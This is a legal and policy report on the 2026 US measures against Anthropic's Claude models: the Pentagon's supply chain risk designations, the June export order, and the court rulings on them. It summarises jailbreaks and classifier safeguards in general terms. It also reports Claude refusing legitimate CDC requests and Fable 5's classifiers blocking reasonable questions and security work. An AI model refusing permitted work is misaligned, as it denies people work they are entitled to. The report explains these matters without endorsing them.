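# Government bans on deployed frontier AI models: legal powers, company challenges and expert responses

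## What it means to ban an AI model already in use

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Once a company releases one, customers build their work on it, so banning it later takes away a tool they are using. The US government did this twice in 2026, both times to Anthropic, a San Francisco company. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. In June, the Commerce Department issued an export control order, and Anthropic switched off two Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide.

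People call both orders bans, but anyone outside government could still use Claude after the February order, while nobody, American or foreign, could use Fable 5 after the June order.

### Who holds the weights

A trained model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines them as the parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model.

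Most users of a frontier model never have a copy of its weights. They type into a website or an app, or their own software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Servers run the model and send back only the answer. Under this arrangement, called hosted access, the weights never leave the company's servers, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

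Hosted access makes a ban after release easy to carry out, because the company only has to stop answering requests. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, and the company pulled both models within hours. A shutdown can also cut off people the government did not target. The letter concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans as well.

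The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download the model, modify it and run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall the copies or switch them off. Safeguards are also easier to remove from an open-weight model. A government can forbid the developer to offer further downloads, or forbid its own citizens to use the model, but existing copies will still work. Katherine Forrest (2026) makes the same point about the June order in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*, arguing that action after release may fail against open models or any model whose weights have leaked.

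How much this matters depends on how far open models lag behind. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the lag at less than a year, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it at several months. If the gap stays that small, shutting down a hosted model keeps its abilities out of general use for months rather than years.

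The Pentagon used an in-between arrangement. Anthropic supplies a special version of Claude, called Claude Gov, to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, and the customer runs it on its own systems. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model deployed this way. The model also does not change on its own. To provide an updated version, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon tests before replacing the old one. The customer decides when to shut the model down, and may be slow to do so. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude.

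### Four kinds of restriction

The word "ban" covers several legal acts that bind different people.

| Restriction | Who is barred from what | Legal source |
|---|---|---|
| Bar on government purchase and use | Agencies, and contractors in their work for those agencies, may not buy or use the model | Two supply chain statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Export licence requirement | The company may not give foreign persons access without a licence | Export Administration Regulations, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
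| Data protection or online safety order | The company may not handle residents' data, or offer the service, in one country | That country's own statute, or in Europe the General Data Protection Regulation |
| Hold at the government's request | Nobody, in law; the company agrees to delay or narrow a release | None that compels; Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary review |

A purchase bar is formally a customer's decision to stop buying, but it is more serious because it extends to contractors' work and labels the supplier a "supply chain risk". Both statutes let an agency exclude a supplier that poses such a risk, which roughly means the risk that someone will sabotage or manipulate the product. Under Section 3252, which covers the Pentagon's national security systems, the risk must come from an "adversary", while under 41 U.S.C. 4713 it can come from "any person". Under both statutes,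 the head of the agency must first find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Section 4713 also requires the agency to give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, though the agency may postpone this if it finds an urgent national security interest.

Export law regulates the seller. If a company in the United States shows controlled technology to a foreign employee, that counts as an export to the employee's country (a "deemed export"), so the June order covered Anthropic's foreign staff. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without public rulemaking, by sending an "is informed" letter. Rozenshtein notes that the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before used export controls to restrict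 access to an AI model. It is disputed whether typing a question into a model on an American server counts as an export.

Regulators who enforce data protection or online safety law usually object to how a service handles personal data or what it shows children, and may have no view on how capable the model is. Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT on such grounds in 2023, while the model kept running elsewhere.

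A hold by request is the hardest of these to define, because developers don't have to comply. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before release, and disclaims any mandatory licensing. The law firm HSF Kramer cites press reports that the administration then asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations. Strictly speaking, such a hold keeps a new model from most of the public without taking anything away from existing users. But the firm doubts how voluntary the arrangement is, and its doubt is reasonable. The export order against Anthropic came ten days after the executive order, so a developer asked to wait has reason to fear similar action if it refuses.

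### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Anthropic limits what people can do with Claude by training the model to decline dangerous requests, running separate monitoring systems alongside it, and having customers agree to a usage policy as a contract term. On Pentagon systems, the usage policy was only a contract term, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see what the Pentagon typed. The February dispute began over two clauses of that policy, on autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans. The June order was about a gap in the technical safeguards of a public product.

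The classifier is the most important of those technical safeguards here. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers as smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block it when a request or answer looks harmful. Classifiers can miss harmful content and flag harmless content, so the company sets them to block some requests that are probably innocent, as a safety margin. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than before. Users see the effect when the model refuses reasonable questions.

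A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to refuse, usually by wording the request in an odd or devious way. Some jailbreaks obtain only harmless answers that the safeguards block as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak obtains one specific kind of dangerous help. A universal jailbreak opens up a whole class of dangerous help, and is the kind that developers fear.

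No developer can promise that a model has no jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) conceded that perfect resistance is probably impossible for any company at present, and that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Anthropic has an interest in lowering expectations, but outside evidence points the same way. The 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report*, which predates Fable 5, found that skilled attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Developers therefore stack several imperfect barriers, a strategy called defence in depth, so that an attacker who gets past one still meets the next. With Fable 5, Anthropic also kept customer data for 30 days so that it could detect and stop successful attacks.

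Every deployed model has jailbreaks, so a government learns very little from the existence of one. It needs to know how severe the jailbreak is, but the industry has no agreed scale for measuring that. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what available tools already allow, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. A company might favour a scale on which its own lapse scores low, but a regulator deciding whether to pull a model would need answers to much the same questions.

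### Why finding software flaws cuts both ways

In June, the government was worried about the model's skill at finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let an outsider do something the software's makers did not intend. People who maintain a program look for these flaws to repair them, but intruders also look for them to write exploits, which are pieces of code that use a flaw to break in. Both would ask the model to read the code and say what is wrong with it, so no one can tell from the request alone who is asking.

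The two uses become distinct only later in the process. Anthropic's classifiers treat a request to build a chain of exploits as clearly harmful and a request to find vulnerabilities as ambiguous. They block both in Fable 5, so some legitimate security work does not get done.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, made the problem acute. Forrest recounts that, in the company's own testing, the model found vulnerabilities in all operating systems and all browsers. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave it to a group of organisations that run or supply critical infrastructure, some 20 at first and later 150, so that defenders could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. The programme was called Project Glasswing. In June the company offered two versions of one underlying model: Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for trusted Glasswing partners,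 and Fable 5, with many more, for everyone.

Any restriction on such a model therefore harms security in some ways as well as helping it in others. The June order shut out would-be attackers, but also the Glasswing partners, who were using Mythos 5 for defence.

### How a company can fight back

To get a US court to overturn an agency's decision, a company has to show a legal fault, not just that the judge would have decided otherwise. Anthropic argued three main faults in the Pentagon cases.

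The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) lets a court set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or contrary to law. An action is arbitrary and capricious if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. Courts defer to the agency, and the company carries the burden of proof. The judge looks mainly at the administrative record, the documents the agency says it relied on. If the company wins, the court can cancel the action or send it back for the agency to fix, sometimes leaving it in force in the meantime. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from APA review, so an APA challenge to an export order is much weaker. Anthropic never took the June order to court.

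Due process under the Fifth Amendment normally requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it finally takes away a protected interest, unless there is real urgency. A company can show such an interest under what lawyers call "stigma-plus", which means harm to its reputation together with the loss of a legal benefit, such as the right to compete for government contracts. Harm to its reputation alone is not enough. The judge then weighs the company's interest, the risk of error under the procedure the agency used, and the burden of providing more procedure.

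A First Amendment retaliation claim depends on the government's motive. The company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motivating factor in that response. The government must then prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech. In disputes over AI bans, the main question is usually whether officials were punishing an opinion or rejecting a contract term, and judges can interpret the same events differently.

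Anthropic filed two lawsuits over what looked to most people like one blacklisting, because the statute determines where a company can sue. It challenged the Section 3252 designation in a federal trial court in San Francisco. Congress sent challenges under 41 U.S.C. 4713 directly to the federal appeals court in Washington and barred other courts from hearing them, as the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains.

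Court cases take months, so much of the early dispute is over whether the ban applies in the meantime. A preliminary injunction is a temporary order that forbids the government to enforce its decision until the judge rules. A stay suspends the decision while a court reviews it. To get either, the company must show that it will probably win and that waiting would cause it harm that money cannot later repair. The court also weighs the harm to the other side and the public interest. Anthropic got an injunction against one designation in San Francisco in March. In April the Washington court refused to stay a similar designation, which therefore remained in force for months while the first was blocked. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges refused the stay even though they thought the company would likely "suffer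 some irreparable harm".

Neither ruling settled who was right. In a summary judgment, the judge settles that question without a trial because the two sides do not genuinely dispute any fact that matters. The loser can appeal to a higher court.

### The events of 2026 in the United States

The court papers, Anthropic's notices and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* give these dates.

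- **27 February:** Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth announces a bar on military contractors.
- **3 March:** Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk.
- **9 March:** Anthropic sues in San Francisco and in Washington.
- **26 March:** Judge Lin grants a preliminary injunction.
- **7 April:** Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing.
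- **8 April:** The D.C. Circuit refuses a stay.
- **2 June:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- **9 June:** Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- **12 June:** The Commerce Department issues the export control order; Anthropic suspends both models.
- **Late June:** News outlets report that the administration has asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6.
- **26 June:** The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations.
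- **30 June:** The Commerce Department lifts the controls.
- **1 July:** Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 worldwide.
- **27 August:** Judge Lin grants Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims.
- **25 September:** The D.C. Circuit upholds the other designation, 2–1.
- **13 October:** Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which is still open in November.

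## The February 2026 order to stop using Claude and the ruling against it

According to evidence later put before the court, the Pentagon was satisfied with Anthropic as a supplier until early 2026. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through the contractor Palantir, and the Pentagon had Claude Gov from March 2025. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had loosened its usage policy for these customers, allowing uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Throughout, it prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons pick and attack targets without a person deciding.

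Those two limits led to a lawsuit. Most of what follows comes from the order that Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August. She had both sides' emails and sworn statements, which agree on the main events.

### "All lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted to replace every usage restriction with a clause letting the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop two.

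From 4 December to 4 March, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that Congress and the courts did not anticipate. If he was right about the second point, a promise to follow the law would protect Americans less than it sounds. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

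Pentagon officials objected mainly to a supplier setting the terms. On 9 January Hegseth instructed his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. In early February Michael told the press that a company cannot sell AI to the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Pentagon, and then not "let it do Department of War things". By then both sides were arguing in public. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and newspapers quoted Hegseth as refusing to use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

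Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 pm on Friday 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon and every other agency. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential to national security. It is hard to believe both threats, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to keep using and the second that the government needs it. Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

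### The posts of 27 February

At 3:47 pm on the Friday, before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that Anthropic was a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that had tried to strong-arm the military. He directed every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for heavier users such as the Pentagon. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition.

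A little over an hour later, in a post on X, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and directed the Pentagon to designate it a supply chain risk. He went further, announcing that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Within hours, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon (Huamani, 2026, *Judge*).

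The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, suspended Claude on its shared AI platform that same day, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). That Saturday, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude. The following week, the Treasury ended all use of Claude and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. The Department of Homeland Security put firewall blocks in place. A few bodies named in the lawsuit, including the Social Security Administration and the Federal Reserve Board, seem to have done nothing.

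Defence contractors also began looking for ways to stop relying on Claude, and one Anthropic partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of being associated with it. The company estimated that, if the measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. Anthropic produced these estimates for a lawsuit, so they may be high, but the government offered no evidence against them.

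Lin's preliminary injunction of 26 March stopped most of this. CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* reported that it restored the situation before the posts, but that she delayed its effect for seven days so the government could appeal. In her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, she called it an "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it.

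### What Section 3252 allows

Neither Trump nor Hegseth cited a statute in his post. The legal basis came a few days later, in a letter dated 3 March that invoked Section 3252. (A second letter invoked the broader procurement statute, and Anthropic challenged it separately in Washington.)

Congress passed Section 3252 as part of the 2011 defence authorisation act, out of concern that foreign-made components left military networks open to attack. The law defined a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system, plant harmful functions in it or otherwise subvert it in order to spy on, disrupt or degrade it. National security systems include those used in intelligence, military command and weapons. In 2012 the Pentagon told its staff that the danger came from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements. The Pentagon had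 never labelled an American company a supply chain risk before Anthropic.

Before excluding a supplier, the secretary has to consult procurement officials and make the written finding that no milder measure would be enough. He also notifies committees of Congress and explains which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Under Pentagon regulations, senior officials must first make a joint recommendation based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

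A supplier can therefore be excluded from national security systems, as a contractor or a subcontractor. The statute does not let the secretary control other agencies' purchases or tell contractors whom they may deal with in the rest of their business. The three measures against Anthropic compare as follows.

| Measure | Who had to stop | What they had to stop | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Every federal agency | All use of Anthropic's technology | None cited |
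| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Every company doing business with the US military | Any commercial activity with Anthropic | None, as the government later conceded |
| Formal designation, 3 March | The Pentagon, and contractors supplying its national security systems | Using Anthropic as a contractor or subcontractor in those systems | Section 3252 |

Read literally, Hegseth's post barred a company that used Claude in its customer service chatbot from selling boots to the army. The designation was far narrower. At a hearing in March, government lawyers agreed that it would not stop a contractor with an ordinary licence for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from using it to write software for a national security system. It would be odd for the Pentagon to allow this if it really feared sabotage.

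Officials went beyond the narrow version, however. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks, not only the national security ones. The government admitted that Hegseth had no authority for his commercial ban, but he never withdrew it, and his lawyers refused to agree to an injunction against it. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce such a ban quietly by declining to give new contracts to companies that ignored it.

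### The four-page memorandum

Michael set out the reasons for the designation in a four-page memorandum dated Monday 2 March, one working day after Hegseth's post, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. He argued that AI models are easy to manipulate, and that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt that the military had crossed a red line. He also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He wrote that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

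Michael then explained why he thought a manageable business disagreement had become an unacceptable threat. He said the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, when it asked for an approval role in operational decisions, and when it began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Finally, he said, during active military operations, someone in Anthropic's leadership had questioned how the military was using Claude.

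Several of these points failed in court. Anthropic cannot access a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, and the model cannot drift, because its weights do not change. Michael based the claim of an "approval role" on his recollection that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. A clumsy exception procedure is not sabotage, though a commander would understandably dislike having to phone a company during an operation. The question about the operation came from one unnamed executive, who put it to a software vendor. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop the operation, and before 27 February Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

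### The argument from trust

By the summer, the government's lawyers had stopped claiming that Anthropic could switch Claude off during a mission. They now argued that the company might hide something in a future version, and that the Pentagon could not trust it not to. James Harlow of the Justice Department made this case at length at the hearing on 30 July, which Parloff (2026) recorded in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*.

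Harlow compared buying AI with buying rifles. An army can take a rifle apart to check that the manufacturer built it to specification, but nobody can do that with a frontier model, and the developer has access to its inner workings that the customer lacks. Each new version gives the developer another chance to add an undisclosed guardrail that reflects its own moral views. As an example, he cited a 2025 episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in which Claude refused some of the agency's legitimate requests; a similar refusal in combat could lead to deaths.

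Lin asked what set Anthropic apart from other suppliers. Harlow listed its refusal of the clause, the executive's question about the operation, its public disclosure of the negotiations, and an internal message hostile to the Pentagon's leaders. He argued that the government was treating this speech as evidence of how the company might behave, not punishing it.

The worry about opacity is serious, but as Anthropic's lawyer Michael Mongan replied, it applies to every AI developer. The government eventually conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's evidence against Anthropic in particular was weak. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial Claude rather than the government version, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. Amodei wrote the internal message on 27 February, but it reached the press only on 4 March, so it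 can hardly have influenced a designation signed on 3 March. Pentagon staff and outside cloud providers also test each new model before anyone deploys it. The government offered no evidence that these tests would miss a planted flaw, though a better-prepared defence might have tried to provide some.

Mongan also pointed out that a saboteur trying to corrupt the Pentagon's software would sign whatever the Pentagon wanted and then do the damage in secret, rather than start a public argument over two contract clauses.

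### Punishment for speech

Lin's 59-page final order begins its legal analysis with the First Amendment claim. The government first argued that the case involved no speech, only a supplier's position in a contract negotiation. Lin rejected this, relying on Supreme Court cases in which contract talks or business dealings had raised free speech questions. Amodei had argued in essays and interviews about how far a government should be able to use AI, which is plainly a public question. The government did not dispute that its measures would frighten an ordinary speaker.

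Lin relied mostly on the officials' own words to determine their motive. Hegseth had complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology". Michael had listed the company's conduct in the press among his reasons for calling it a threat. The posts came the day after Amodei's public refusal. She thought announcing the penalty on social media before anyone had begun the formal process made little sense except as a way to make an example of the company.

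The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without Anthropic's speech. It argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause but never spoken to a journalist. Lin answered that the two limits had been in place for two years, during which officials praised Claude and raised Anthropic's security clearances, and that nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute had reached the newspapers. Government lawyers had also written that the Pentagon feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as an admission that signing the contract would not have protected Anthropic.

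The second answer is less convincing than the first. At the 24 February meeting, Hegseth had made the designation depend only on whether Anthropic accepted the clause by Friday. If he meant it, signing would have prevented the designation, and refusing would have led to it even if Anthropic had stayed silent. The timing supports Lin's ruling better, since newspapers had been covering the dispute since January when Hegseth made his threat. The breadth of the penalties also helps Anthropic. Refusing a contract clause is a reason to end the contract, but it is much harder to see why it should stop a housing regulator from using Claude.

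The government also asked the court to apply a legal test more favorable to it. Public employers may restrict their employees' speech more than a government may restrict its citizens' speech, and courts have extended this to contractors. The test, named after the 1968 case *Pickering v. Board of Education*, weighs the value of the speech against the government's needs as an employer. Lin held that it does not apply when the government uses powers that no employer has, such as ordering other companies to boycott a supplier. She found that Anthropic would have won under that test anyway, because the measures went so far beyond the feared risk.

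At the July hearing she had asked whether the government could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president. Harlow would not answer yes or no. He said the Supreme Court had never recognised dislike of criticism as a legitimate interest, but he did not want to rule out an argument in a future case.

### No notice and no hearing

The due process claim met the stigma-plus test because the government had both officially labelled Anthropic an adversary and taken away its right to compete for federal work. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing, citing news reports from April and June. Lin gave the reports little weight because her injunction had already been protecting the company for weeks by then.

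Anthropic knew that the Pentagon disliked its contract terms, but it didn't learn the factual case for calling it a security risk until after it had sued. Nine days before Lin ruled, the D.C. Circuit had decided a similar case brought by Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. The appeals court held that, unless the government shows a particular need for speed, it must first notify the company, disclose the unclassified evidence and let it respond in writing. Lin saw no good reason to give an American supplier less protection.

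She found no such urgency here. The Pentagon controls when it installs a new model, so it could have delayed any risky update while it heard Anthropic's case. Hegseth had also allowed six months to stop using the existing model, and people don't usually keep using a product for that long if they expect an enemy to sabotage it. A hearing might also have changed the result. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and the company could have explained in a single meeting that it had no way to do that.

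### The statute and its safeguards

Lin then considered, under the APA, whether Anthropic fitted the definition in Section 3252. Michael had argued that by insisting on restrictive terms the company was seizing an "operational veto", which made it a supply chain risk. She held that Congress was concerned with covert acts and hacking, and that openly refusing a contract term is neither. Many defence suppliers could slip something unwanted into an update if they wished. Anthropic differed in that it asked questions and explained its refusal in public. If that were enough, the secretary could blacklist any supplier he found difficult, and Congress's limits in the statute would mean nothing. She reached this conclusion while giving the Pentagon as much deference as the law allows.

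The Pentagon also made procedural errors and, according to Lin, conceded them. Hegseth had written that less intrusive measures were not available, but nothing in the file showed that anyone had considered any. The six identical letters he sent to congressional committees omitted the discussion of alternatives that the statute requires. The risk assessment came from Michael, but it should have come from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said his office had taken over AI assessments after a reorganisation, but the Pentagon had not changed the regulation to reflect this.

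The government argued that these errors were harmless because Hegseth would have made the same decision anyway. Lin disagreed, because an error is harmless only if it clearly had no effect, and she could not assume that Hegseth would have ignored better information or that Congress would have stayed silent after a proper briefing. It would also be strange if an official could bypass a safeguard by showing that he had already made up his mind.

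The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on commercial activity and did not defend it. It argued only that his post was not a final decision that a court could review. Lin found that the decision was final, relying on the post's closing words, "This decision is final".

She also ruled that nine agencies, including the Pentagon, the Treasury and the State Department, had cut Anthropic off through orders that the law did not authorise. Five others, including NASA and the Department of Commerce, won on this claim because the record did not show that they had gone beyond interim steps.

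### Whether the stated reasons were the real ones

An agency also breaks the APA if the reasons it gives a court are not its real reasons. Lin concluded that the Pentagon had probably done this, based in large part on the sequence of events. Hegseth ordered the designation on a Friday, Michael's risk analysis was dated the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the designation on the Tuesday. The government pointed out, citing a 2022 Supreme Court case, that officials may have a preference before they study a question, but the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering.

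The explanation changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In a second sworn statement a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates.

Michael's own emails were further evidence of this. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, he wrote to Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here." In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. Michael's email could have an innocent explanation if the contract terms were the problem, since an official can think a supplier too risky on its present terms and still hope to negotiate better ones. But the Pentagon told the court that it feared sabotage, which a new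 clause would not prevent.

### The claim Anthropic lost

Anthropic also argued that Trump had no power to give his order. Courts can stop agencies from carrying out a presidential order that rests on neither a statute nor the Constitution. The Supreme Court did this in 1952, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, when it blocked President Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

Lin ruled for the government. Anthropic had cited four procurement statutes only in passing, and the Supreme Court has held that a president who exceeds his authority under a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. The company had not shown that Trump clearly lacked constitutional authority to tell agencies which technology to stop using.

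Lin blocked the presidential order because it punished a critic and came without notice, which limits what the case means for later bans. If a president gave a company a chance to respond and then told agencies to drop its AI model for reasons unrelated to anyone's speech, the order might well survive the same challenge.

### What the court ordered

Lin decided to cancel the designation and Hegseth's directive and to issue a permanent injunction to stop agencies from resuming enforcement of Trump's order. The government had asked her to return the designation to the Pentagon to be corrected while leaving it in force. According to Parloff, Harlow told her in July that the Pentagon would probably correct any oversights and reach the same decision. Lin refused because the Pentagon's decision was flawed in substance as well as procedure, and because the government had not shown that five months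 under the preliminary injunction had caused any harm. She also refused to delay the new injunction by a week.

None of this obliges the Pentagon to use Claude. Lin wrote in her final order that it was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and she had made the same point in March. Harlow had already told her that the Pentagon was winding down its use of Anthropic's products and expected to finish by 30 September. Most other agencies were still working with the company in July, according to Mongan, though two had paused their contracts. The ruling was therefore valuable to Anthropic mainly for its business with customers other than the Pentagon.

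### Criticism and appeals

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, objected to the ruling the next day. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that judges may review national security decisions but argued that Lin had underestimated the Pentagon's problem. He said that a company embedded in military systems that keeps a veto over lawful operations creates an operational risk, even if it never intends sabotage, and that officials who answer to voters should set the terms of war, not companies.

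Lin's ruling is compatible with much of Thayer's argument. It leaves the Pentagon free to remove the veto by dropping the supplier. The risk Thayer describes may be real, but Section 3252 does not cover it, because the statute requires an adversary and something like sabotage. His argument is a better case for changing the statute than for using it this way.

He has a stronger point where Claude reaches the Pentagon inside another company's product, because declining to buy from Anthropic does not keep Claude out of what contractors supply. When the government raised this problem, Lin replied that Michael had not mentioned it in his memorandum and that ordinary procurement rules seemed able to deal with it. But the rule she cited applies only to suppliers that are already excluded or facing exclusion, and it exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, so it may not solve the problem as easily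 as she suggests.

The government appealed the preliminary injunction on 2 April to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026). It did not ask for an emergency stay. Later that month the Ninth Circuit put the appeal on hold at both sides' request because a decision in the parallel Washington case might narrow the issues, according to MLex's *US appeal of loss to Anthropic stayed by US Ninth Circuit* (2026). The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion at issue in the Washington case on 25 September. Anthropic's petition for a rehearing was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) assessed its chances in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

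A final judgment ordinarily replaces a preliminary injunction, so the appeal on hold probably matters less now than an appeal against the August judgment would. The day after the ruling, Huamani wrote that the government would probably fight it. As of late November, there seems to be no public report of an appeal against the judgment.

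## The second Pentagon exclusion and the ruling that upheld it

Anthropic remains excluded as a Pentagon supplier despite Judge Lin's August ruling in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, because Hegseth had excluded the company twice. Lin had no power to review the second exclusion, which Hegseth made on 3 March through a determination under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld that exclusion on 25 September by two votes to one.

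### Two letters and two statutes

The Pentagon does not seem to have explained in public why it used two statutes, but their different scopes suggest a reason. Section 3252 covers only national security systems, while FASCSA covers an agency's information technology more generally. In the same week as the two letters, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude from every department system, which Section 3252 alone could hardly justify. Having two exclusions also meant that Claude stayed out when Lin struck one down.

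FASCSA is easier to satisfy as well, because Congress defined "supply chain risk" more broadly in it.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage the system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage the product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
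| With what result | Surveilling, denying, disrupting or otherwise "degrading" the system | Surveilling, denying, disrupting or otherwise "manipulating" the product's function, use or operation |
| Where a supplier can sue | A federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit only |

The term "adversary" covers only someone hostile, while "person" covers anyone. Subverting or degrading a system harms it, but people often manipulate things without harming them.

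A supplier has 60 days after notice to petition the D.C. Circuit. Congress often sends challenges to agency decisions straight to an appeals court when it wants a quick answer and consistent rulings. Starting there gave Anthropic one fewer round of appeal and narrowed the case to the Pentagon's choice of its own suppliers. The judges did not have to rule on Trump's order to every agency or Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings, which had badly hurt the government's case in San Francisco.

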